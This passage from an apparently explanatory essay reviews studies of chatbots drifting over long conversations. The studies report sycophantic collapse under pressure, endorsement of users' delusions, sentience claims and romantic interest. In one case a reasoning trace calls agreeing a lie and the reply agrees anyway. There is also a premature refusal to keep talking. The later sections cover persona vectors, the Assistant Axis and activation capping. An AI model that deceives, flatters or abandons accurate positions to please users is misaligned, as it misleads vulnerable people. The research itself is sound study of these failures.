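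The other two models became more corrective. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 without history to 2.71 with the first 50 turns, and stayed near that level with all 116. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47. Without history, GPT-5.2 Instant treated Lee's administrator rights as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto. With the history, it quoted his earlier statements as warning signs and apologised for having played along. Claude often stopped the conversation, said it was not Anima and asked Lee to contact someone.

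The full history affected Claude too, however. In one reply, Claude discouraged Lee from recruiting followers but told him, "I'm not saying the awakening isn't real."

Outright praise of Lee was rare in both groups, and some of the most harmful replies took his beliefs for granted without praising him at all. This fits the lack of a clear effect on sycophancy in DelusionEval, and it suggests that counting compliments is a poor way to measure whether a chatbot has adopted a user's stance.

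The study is small, with one history, 12 test messages per condition and one reply for nearly every combination. The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much history the model had received. I still find the split convincing because the differences are so large. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude averaged 0.12 and 0.26 on risk across all conditions, while the other three models averaged at least 1.5.

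A plausible explanation is that the conversation history gives a model both a pattern to continue and evidence about the user. A single message claiming root access to reality could come from a novelist or someone joking. After 50 turns with Lee, the same message is much more likely to come from someone who is ill. GPT-4o mostly continued the pattern, while GPT-5.2 Instant mostly used the evidence about the user.

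### Why did GPT-5.4 get worse?

GPT-5.4 got worse with more context in DelusionEval, although GPT-5.2 Instant, an earlier model from the same company, had improved with it.

The two studies use different baselines. Nearly all of GPT-5.2 Instant's gain came between no history and 50 turns. In DelusionEval, the baseline already includes up to 20 messages, so GPT-5.4 had often seen some signs of trouble before the researchers added anything. Further messages may then add little new evidence of trouble but much more of a pattern for the model to follow. If a model's safety first rises with context and later falls, both studies could be right. Claude's small decline between 50 and 116 turns would fit this explanation, though the sample was small.

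The conversations also differ in content. Nicholls and colleagues designed Lee's story to escalate, with advice from psychiatrists, and their test messages mostly describe obvious symptoms or dangerous plans. Real chats are less focused. In one DelusionEval stretch the user talks about lunch and packing for a cruise, and in others the message to answer is just "I love you" or "Of course." It's easier to recognise a crisis when a user says that his reflection is evil than from messages like these.

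Scoring might explain part of the rise in delusional behaviour, since mystical language counts towards it, but it can't easily explain why GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm less often. GPT-5.4 may also be worse than its predecessor at resisting the influence of a long history. Running both models on both sets of conversations would test this. Until someone does, my guess is that the starting point and the vagueness of real messages account for most of the disagreement.

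### Context without delusions

The effect also occurs outside delusional conversations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, and then asked the question again. They use "belief" to mean only the answer a model gives.

In one version, each model debated another model for ten rounds about a moral dilemma or about whether to comply with a risky request. GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. In another version, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own research instead, only 1.7% of its answers changed, so random variation between answers can't explain much of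 the 13.5%.

These results suggest that the amount of text matters less than its content. Ten rounds of argument moved GPT-5 about four times as often as a book's worth of reading did, although the comparison is rough because the questions were different. But when Geng and colleagues varied the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts. With progressive texts, shifts mostly appeared early or not at all. This part of the study used only four texts.

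The researchers also tested models' actions, such as which tool they chose when each choice implied a position. During two to ten rounds of one-sided persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated answers early, while their actions kept shifting as the conversation got longer. A test that only measures stated opinions could therefore miss some of the later change.

Geng and colleagues measured how far the answers moved, not whether the new ones were better, so none of this shows that the changes were bad. People would want a model's answer to change in response to a good argument.

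### Tests through the API and conversations in ChatGPT

Nicholls and colleagues sent their test messages through an API, which programmers use to connect software to a model. Ordinary users talk to ChatGPT through its website or app, where OpenAI may add a system prompt, filters and other layers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether the access method makes a difference in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*.

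The study uses an adapted version of Spiral-Bench, a benchmark by Sam Paech, who is also one of the study's authors. In Spiral-Bench, the language model Kimi K2 plays an impressionable user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 grades the tested chatbot's replies. The conversations are live rather than replayed, so the chatbot can steer them in a better direction, but the user's messages also differ from one chatbot to another.

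Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the 30 opening prompts with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through the API and in ChatGPT, for a total of 56 conversations. For the ChatGPT half, research assistants copied every message across by hand. They looked for four good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and four bad ones, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in ChatGPT than through the API, though the gap was smaller. So no simple correction would turn API results into predictions about the app. Moore and colleagues suspect that replays understate the problem, but the GPT-4o result points in the opposite direction. However, Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats and could not test memory, one of the features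 Moore and colleagues suspect.

The finding most relevant to drift is that GPT-4o and GPT-5, both used in ChatGPT, suggested outside help at similar rates overall but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, even though the simulated user kept spiralling. GPT-5 made few suggestions at the start and more as the conversation continued, with a peak near the end. An average over the whole conversation would hide this difference.

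The grading was noisy, with the two human graders' scores for single turns correlating at only 0.41, but the main results held whichever grader the researchers used. The twenty-turn conversations were also much shorter than the three weeks Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT. Other simulations move even faster. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), the user's delusion hardens between the seventh and ninth turns.

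### Do newer models drift less?

Newer models often behave better, which can mean that they start from a safer level or that they hold that level for longer. Most comparisons between generations measure only the level. The table gives some of DelusionEval's results for stretches of up to 20 messages, without extra history. Each figure is the percentage of replies that showed a behaviour, in stretches chosen for that behaviour.

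| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o (rerun) | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
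| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then got much better in later versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but expressed romantic interest just as often. Among the Claude models, the newest and largest expressed the most romantic interest, but the models differ in both size and age, so the result can't be clearly attributed to either. Extra reasoning before the reply made little difference in the two models where Moore and colleagues tested it.

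A low score for endorsing delusions isn't always a sign of good judgement. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed them, but it also discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of the relevant replies.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring change over time. The researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a user who slides from stress and worries about online privacy into psychotic beliefs. Each model's own replies stayed in the conversation, so no model had to continue from another's mistakes. Four psychology students rated how far each reply showed recognition that the user might be ill.

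Within each company, later models tended to recognise the problem sooner. GPT-4o first described the user's experiences in clinical terms on day 22, and GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on day 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Claude Haiku 3.5 was an exception, since it is older than Claude Sonnet 4 but first used clinical terms on day 22. Four of the models never recognised the problem, and as the month went on they explained less and gave more emotional support.

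Recognising the user's illness early did not always lead to a good response. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the user to stop talking to it on day 3, when he had reported only a bad night and worries about being watched through his devices. Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the illness and kept comforting the user, but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot, which had become part of his delusion. Each model had only one conversation, and the user got sicker as it went on, so the study can't separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of his worsening illness.

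Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant came out within four weeks of each other, but in the study by Nicholls and colleagues, Gemini got worse with more context while Claude and GPT-5.2 Instant got better. Release date alone doesn't explain this difference, and what the companies trained their models to do seems to matter more.

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models usually start out safer, and several become firmer as a user's condition becomes clearer. Whether they stay safe over hundreds of messages is much less certain. DelusionEval tested this only on GPT-5.4, which got worse. Results can also go out of date without a new release. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in Spiral-Bench's August 2025 tests. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the model of the same name that October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

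## Does a user's approval or pressure move the chatbot's stance?

Giving a chatbot more of a conversation doesn't show which of the user's actions matter. Other experiments vary whether the user disagrees, argues, cites evidence or talks about himself. Most of them pressure the chatbot to abandon a position, which limits what they can explain about delusional spirals, because in those the user usually welcomed what the chatbot wrote.

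### Persistent disagreement

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a user who is wrong and never backs down. The tested chatbot first answers a question containing a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The simulated user then objects to each reply in a single colloquial sentence, for up to 25 turns in all. It adapts to the chatbot's latest reply and picks from 24 tactics, 23 of which are fallacies.

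Tang and colleagues used 100 questions with false facts and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 scored each reply from 4 down to 0 on how firmly it held the correct position. A score of 0, which they call collapse, means that the chatbot asserted the user's claim as a general truth in its own voice. A polite or partial concession doesn't count. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each commercial model had collapsed.

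| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

In 2 to 8 of each model's false-fact collapses, the chatbot had failed to give the correct answer even before the user applied any pressure. Claude also judged its own replies, though a human who labelled 100 turns without seeing the verdicts agreed with Claude on 88.

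Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, which is clearly right. It is less clear that pressure wears a chatbot down. Each conversation stops at the first collapse, so the total can only rise with more turns. If a chatbot had the same chance h of collapsing at every turn, the share that had collapsed after T turns would be

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 5%, this gives 23% after five turns and 72% after 25, close to GPT-5.6 Terra's results on false facts, even though the chance of giving in on each turn never rises. Later challenges succeeded less often. Claude collapsed on 42 of the 100 false-fact questions in the first five turns, on 20 of the remaining 58 in the next five, and on only 2 of the last 28 in the final five. It probably gave in first on the questions it found hardest to defend. A persistent user gets many chances to succeed, but SPINE doesn't show that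 each attempt makes the next one more likely to work.

The chatbot's position weakened most often when the simulated user made emotional appeals, in 44.3% of those turns. But the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the chatbot's position was already weakening.

Some models produce a written reasoning trace before they reply. In the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, the trace still contained the correct position 50–89% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to agreeing with the user about the traffic lights at turn 12. Its trace included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. A trace doesn't fully show how a model reached its reply, but cases like this are hard to explain as ignorance or honest persuasion.

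Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in conversations with real users. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and identified 37,657 in which the user asked for personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

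Pushback may well have caused some of that difference, but the comparison is observational. Relationship conversations had both more pushback (21%, against an average of 15% in other domains) and more sycophancy, so the topic could explain part of the difference. The grader also considered whether Claude held its position when challenged, and a conversation without a challenge can't fail on that criterion.

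Anthropic then built synthetic training scenarios from the patterns of pushback it had found. To test newer models, it gave them the beginnings of real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic. In one, a user asked whether his texts were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer under pushback. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training data caused the drop, since much else had changed between the models.

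### Arguments and evidence

When a user offers reasons, a change in the chatbot's stance is harder to judge, because a good reason ought to move it. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played three users in five-turn conversations on each topic: one in favour, one against and one undecided. A second model judged which side the chatbot ended on. The researchers classed a chatbot as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both the supporter and the opponent.

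The median model was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics when the users pressed it for its opinion, and the median was 78.9% when they argued their case without asking for one. Nogueira and colleagues describe the effect of arguing as two to three times higher, but these medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 34.2% to 94.7%, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 only rose from 5.3% to 7.9%. A chatbot that ends up endorsing whichever side it heard last isn't weighing the arguments against each other, even though both sides of a contested question have good ones.

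The researchers judged a smaller sample of 289 conversations turn by turn. In 44.0% of those with a partisan user, the chatbot's first reply did not take the user's side but its last one did. Many of these chatbots started out neutral, so they had no opposing view to give up.

When a chatbot starts neutral, it is also harder to tell whether the user changed its stance. If a chatbot had a fixed opinion that it revealed only when pressed, one of its two partisan users would already share that opinion, so half of its partisan conversations would start neutral and end on the user's side. The reported figure when users asked for opinions was 51.0%, about what such a chatbot would produce. Chatbots did reveal opinions under pressure, and even with an undecided user, 96% had taken a side by the fourth turn.

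The chatbot's final stance is better evidence. By the fifth turn, it was on the user's side in 71% of the partisan conversations where the user asked for its opinion and in 78% of those where the user argued. Fixed opinions could explain agreement in only about half of the conversations.

Nogueira and colleagues also took 200 cases in which a model had sided with one position while talking to an undecided user, and had another model play a user who argued the opposite. The model being tested adopted the user's position in 71.0% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 argued, and in about 59% when either of two weaker models did. Two identical runs gave different verdicts about a fifth of the time, so chance explains some of these changes, but not most of them. The stronger arguer's advantage suggests that the quality of the arguments matters. But Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking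 changed position in only 6–27% of cases, whichever model argued.

False evidence has a less predictable effect. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) put 500 medical questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The user either included a false claim in the question or used it to challenge the model's correct answer. He gave no evidence for the claim, cited a made-up journal article, or cited a made-up expert consensus. The researchers also varied the user's stated profession and whether the model had the verified answer in its system prompt, and ran 1.2 million trials in all.

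| Support for the false claim | Models that gave in, claim in the question (%) | Models that gave in, claim after a correct answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.99 | 8.69 |
| One fake article | 2.53 | 6.63 |
| Fake expert consensus | 3.08 | 5.67 |

Fake evidence therefore made models more likely to accept the false claim when it came in the question, and less likely when it came after their answer. The reasoning traces suggest why. After answering, models spent more of their reasoning examining the fake evidence than when it came with the question. They also reflected more on their earlier answers, which was strongly associated with giving in. Fake evidence may help a model resist at this stage because the model can question the evidence, whereas a user who simply insists leaves it little to examine except its own answer.

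The reversal is an average over five models that behaved differently. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, gave in most often when it was shown a single fake article after answering correctly (12.55%, against 7.91% with no evidence). Ping and colleagues call the second condition "multi-turn", but it contains just one challenge, so the results don't show whether fake evidence would keep becoming less persuasive over a long conversation.

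A user's stated profession had a more consistent effect. After a correct answer, the odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson, and 2.19 times as high for one who claimed to be a medical student. Giving in meant accepting a wrong claim after giving the right answer, although deferring to a doctor about medicine is usually sensible.

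### Personal details and feelings

The users in delusional spirals told their chatbots a lot about themselves. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to separate the effect of information about the user from the effect of the user's arguments. One copy of the model Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while another copy challenged it, under three conditions. In the generic condition, the defender received no information about the challenger. In the personalised condition, it received a short profile with details such as the challenger's age, education and personality. In the "personalized+" condition, the challenger also used that profile to include supposed personal experience in every rebuttal.

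The defender became more likely to switch sides as the rounds went on. In the regression, each round multiplied the odds of a switch by about 1.65 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.50). The profile alone did not significantly increase switching, but the personal stories did. Their coefficient of 0.87 corresponds to about 2.4 times the odds in the generic condition, though this multiple can vary between rounds in the regression.

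In this test, the user's stories moved the model's stance, but information about who he was did not. This result should be read with some caution, because one model played both parts and its instructions allowed the defender to reconsider if the counterarguments warranted it. A personal story can also contain relevant evidence. Kelley and Riedl ran a similar test with advice, in which the user had a long-term goal and kept pressing for something that would undermine it. Personal stories again made the model give way more often, while a profile alone did not.

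In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then added each student's conversation history, or a memory profile drawn from it, before new requests for personal advice and checked whether the model told the user they had done anything wrong.

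Memory profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with replies given no context. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of context. Llama 4 Scout's largest increase, 25%, came with the full conversation history, but it also became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation, so some of its increase was unrelated to the student.

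Jain and colleagues separately tested whether models' explanations of political topics leaned towards the user's views. The explanations did so only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants, by the participants' own ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

A chatbot can move towards a user's view without any insistence, as in this study, because it has enough information to guess what he would like to hear. Kelley and Riedl, by contrast, found that user profiles had no consistent effect on how models assigned blame in moral disputes. Their profiles combined traits at random, which may reveal much less about a person's wishes than two weeks of his own questions. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation is tentative.

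*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that emotional context made replies more hedged and more emotionally reactive, often most when the user's mood was negative. Models expressed disagreement with more hedging and empathy, and agreement with more certainty. A user could therefore think the chatbot's position supports them more than it does.

### Separating warmth from giving in

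Many sycophancy tests don't distinguish giving in from expressing sympathy or changing an answer for good reason. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIGS* that one earlier benchmark, SycEval, counts every changed answer as sycophancy, and that another, ELEPHANT, can penalize a chatbot for acknowledging feelings.

The objection applies more strongly to the debates in Kelley and Riedl's study, where a switch could be a reasonable response to an argument, than to SPINE. SPINE's user is always wrong and its definition of collapse excludes mere politeness, so a change of stance there is hardly ever justified.

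FIGS uses one scale to measure sycophancy and another to measure whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared without distorting it or overriding the user's choices. In one of its examples, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If he writes "I need you to take my side" and the chatbot then calls the delay deliberate, it breaks the rule against yielding to pressure. If he instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the chatbot breaks a different rule by not changing its stance. In either case, it can acknowledge his frustration without affecting its sycophancy score.

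Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios of this kind, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for acknowledgement. In each, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts them to the chatbot's replies. With an ordinary system prompt, the eight tested models failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the sycophancy scenarios, even though the test does not penalise warmth. The most common failure was giving in to pressure when the user offered no new reasons, which occurred in 33% of scenarios on average.

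A system prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to respond properly to what the user had shared from 5.5% to 41.8%. Judged on sycophancy alone, the prompt would have looked like a clear success. Another prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy to 24.9% with no increase in coldness. This shows that a chatbot can become firmer without becoming colder, though the prompt may work less well elsewhere because the researchers tuned it to their own scoring rules.

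No model broke the rule on changing its mind in response to evidence in any of the 16 runs. The scenarios for that rule may have been too easy, so the FIGS benchmark isn't very useful for identifying stubborn chatbots.

Its failure rates are also probably higher than they would be in ordinary conversations. The researchers drafted two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models they tested. They report that sycophancy builds over the conversation, on the evidence that 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. But if failures were spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would come after the first.

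### Praise for a stance already taken

In all these experiments, the user either wants the chatbot to change its position or just gives information about himself. But for much of his time with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks responded enthusiastically to a chatbot that already agreed with him. To test whether such approval moves a chatbot's stance, researchers would need to praise the stance in some conversations, reply neutrally in others, and compare what the chatbot writes next. Such experiments are hard to find, and none of the studies above includes this comparison.

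Kelley and Riedl come closest to testing the effect of a user's approval. In their single-turn test, the user told the model "I strongly agree with your argument", and replies were on average more open to the user's opinion when the model also had his profile. Both versions contained the approving sentence, so the test can't isolate its effect from that of the other text in the prompt. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures praise from models, not users. GPT-5.4, for instance, praised users excessively in 53.9% of its replies on moral reasoning. The Stanford chat logs contain plenty of affection from users, but the evidence from them is only correlational.

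Praise differs from pressure in more than direction. A user who objects is asking for a change and suggesting that the answer was wrong. Since chatbots make mistakes, some reconsideration is reasonable. A user who says thank you isn't asking for a change, and his thanks, if they are informative at all, suggest that the answer was fine. Praise might therefore make a chatbot's stance more stable. If the invented earthquake enthusiast had thanked the chatbot for its honest warning about failed formulas, his approval might have made it more cautious.

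Praise could still produce drift in at least two ways. It could make the whole conversation friendlier, so that disagreement became less likely whatever the chatbot had just written. Or it could entrench each small concession while the user kept making bigger claims, from an interesting formula to a historic one. The pressure experiments can't distinguish between these two effects.

Pressure alone also doesn't explain Brooks's transcript well. If his repeated requests for a reality check counted as pressure, the chatbot resisted it for three weeks. It may have been responding to what he seemed to hope for, which would make his case more like the findings of Jain and colleagues than those of SPINE.

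A better test would replay a conversation up to one of the chatbot's replies, then add a user message that either praises the reply or neutrally acknowledges it. Both versions would be the same length and end with the same question. If s is how strongly the chatbot's next reply supports the user's belief, the effect of praise is s(praise) − s(neutral). Researchers would need to measure this effect after a cautious reply and after an agreeable one. If praise increased support in both cases, approval would make a chatbot more agreeable in general. If praise increased support after an agreeable reply but reduced it after a cautious one, approval would strengthen whatever stance it follows, and drift would also depend on the user repeatedly asking for a little more.

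## What changes inside the model when its persona drifts?

Comparing replies can show that a chatbot's stance has changed, but not why. With open-weight models, researchers can record the numbers a model computes while generating a reply and check whether patterns in them change as the persona drifts.

### Activations and directions

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. Dozens of layers update this vector in turn, and the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final version. The vector's values at each layer are the model's activations. They depend on the text as well as the weights, so they can change during a conversation while the weights stay fixed.

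A list of numbers can also be read as a point in space. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, and that a point's distance along a direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. For activations h and a direction v of length 1, that distance is the projection:

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

In two dimensions, if v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), the projection of h onto v is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Real models use thousands of dimensions.

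A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a personality trait. To find one, researchers prompt the model to display the trait in some replies and suppress it in others, then average the activations in each group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the persona vector as the difference between the two averages. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2025, found persona vectors for seven traits in two small models, including sycophancy, humour and "evil". Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations while it writes. This strengthens the trait, and subtracting the vector weakens it, which is causal evidence that the vector affects the trait. The vectors aren't fully separate, though, and Beckmann and Butlin note that several shift together when developers train a model on new data.

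### The Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to whole characters, using three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, including analyst and ghost. For each role, they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, such as what the character thinks of people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies. Another language model judged whether each reply was in character, and the researchers dropped any role with too few in-character replies. For each remaining role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over the in-character replies to get one vector. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved normally to get a vector for the default Assistant.

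Next they applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. This technique finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components captured 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, but it was nearer the middle on the other components.

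The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the Assistant:

v = mean(default Assistant activations) − mean(role vectors)

The direction found by subtraction points roughly the same way as the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend using the subtraction when repeating the work on another model, because that model's first component might measure something else.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose when steered further.

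The axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axes from two post-trained models and added them to the pre-trained versions, which had not been trained to act as assistants. When asked to complete a sentence about their job, the steered models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a spiritual or religious purpose. Post-training apparently placed the Assistant near one end of a dimension the model had already learned from human writing. This may be why chatbots that lose the Assistant persona so often start to talk about awakening.

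The axis captures only part of the variation in the model's activations. In ordinary chats, the main components of persona space together accounted for 19–34% of it, and much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

### Which conversations move a model along the axis?

Lu and colleagues studied drift by simulating conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each domain, they devised five users with 20 topics each and ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in separate runs. The tested models had no system prompt. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the reply and projected the average onto the axis.

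All three models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened regardless of which model played the user.

The lowest positions on the axis came after messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded an account of its experiences, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice. The last kind shows a weakness of the measure, since a model will move along the axis even when it writes a rougher, more ironic passage only because the user asked for one.

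Lu and colleagues then tested how well a user's message predicts the next reply. They converted about 15,000 messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, then fitted one regression to predict the position pₜ of reply t on the axis and another to predict the change since the previous reply, pₜ − pₜ₋₁. R², the share of variation that a regression accounts for, was 0.53–0.77 for position but only 0.10 for the change.

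Two imaginary models illustrate the contrast. The first always lands at 8 after a technical question and at 3 after an emotional disclosure, wherever it was before. The message predicts its position perfectly but predicts the change badly, because the same disclosure can lower it by five points or not move it at all. In the second model, each disclosure lowers the position by one point. The message then predicts the change perfectly, but it is a bad predictor of position because that depends on how many disclosures came before.

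The real results look much more like the first model. If that is right, the averages fall largely because users' messages become more personal or probing as the conversation continues.

But Lu and colleagues caution that the user's message itself depends on the conversation so far. In one of their case studies, the user tells Qwen, "You're not just pattern matching. I can feel it", which people don't usually say at the start of a conversation. Because the message reflects the earlier conversation, it could predict the model's position even if the model had plenty of momentum.

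Some of the high R² may also reflect the subject of the conversation rather than the model's response to each message. The regression must have pooled several domains, because no single one could have supplied 15,000 messages. A message about a failing software test shows that the conversation is about coding, and coding conversations stay near the Assistant throughout.

Replay experiments avoid both problems because they hold the final message fixed. GPT-4o gave much riskier replies to Lee, the simulated user who believed reality was a simulation, when the same messages followed 116 turns of history. So earlier text can strongly affect what that model writes. Researchers outside OpenAI cannot compare the model's position on the axis with and without that history, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights.

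Any momentum in the drift must also come from the conversation's text. A model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and uses them to compute later ones. But Beckmann and Butlin point out that when a conversation moves to a new server, the same model usually recomputes those results from the transcript and gets nearly identical values. In a small test, they also found that a model's position on the axis while it processed a user's message was largely independent of the persona it had been presenting. The model may therefore recreate the persona at each reply by attending to earlier messages.

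If so, a few messages of a different kind should bring the Assistant back. In one case study, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from the Assistant. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually moved it back. It then refused half the time when asked about getting a fake passport, although it had consistently given unethical answers earlier in the conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens moved models back towards their usual Assistant style in long coding sessions.

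### Does distance from the Assistant lead to harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on a role and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They followed each of 2,750 first turns with 440 harmful questions.

The further a model's first reply was from the Assistant, the more often it gave harmful answers in the second turn. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so distance from the Assistant accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variance in harm rates between openings. Harm very rarely followed replies near the Assistant's end. When replies were far from that end, harm depended on the character the model was playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful. Leaving the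 Assistant persona therefore seems to allow harmful answers but not guarantee them.

To keep the models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activations h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the cap, which despite its name is the minimum projection allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and v is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example. Activations of (2, 1) have a projection of 2. The smaller of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4). The new activations are (3.8, 3.4), with a projection of 2.28 + 2.72 = 5. Activations of (5, 5) have a projection of 7. The smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so the formula does not change them. In both cases, the part of the activations at right angles to the axis stays the same.

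Capping worked best in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. (Anthropic's own summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%.)

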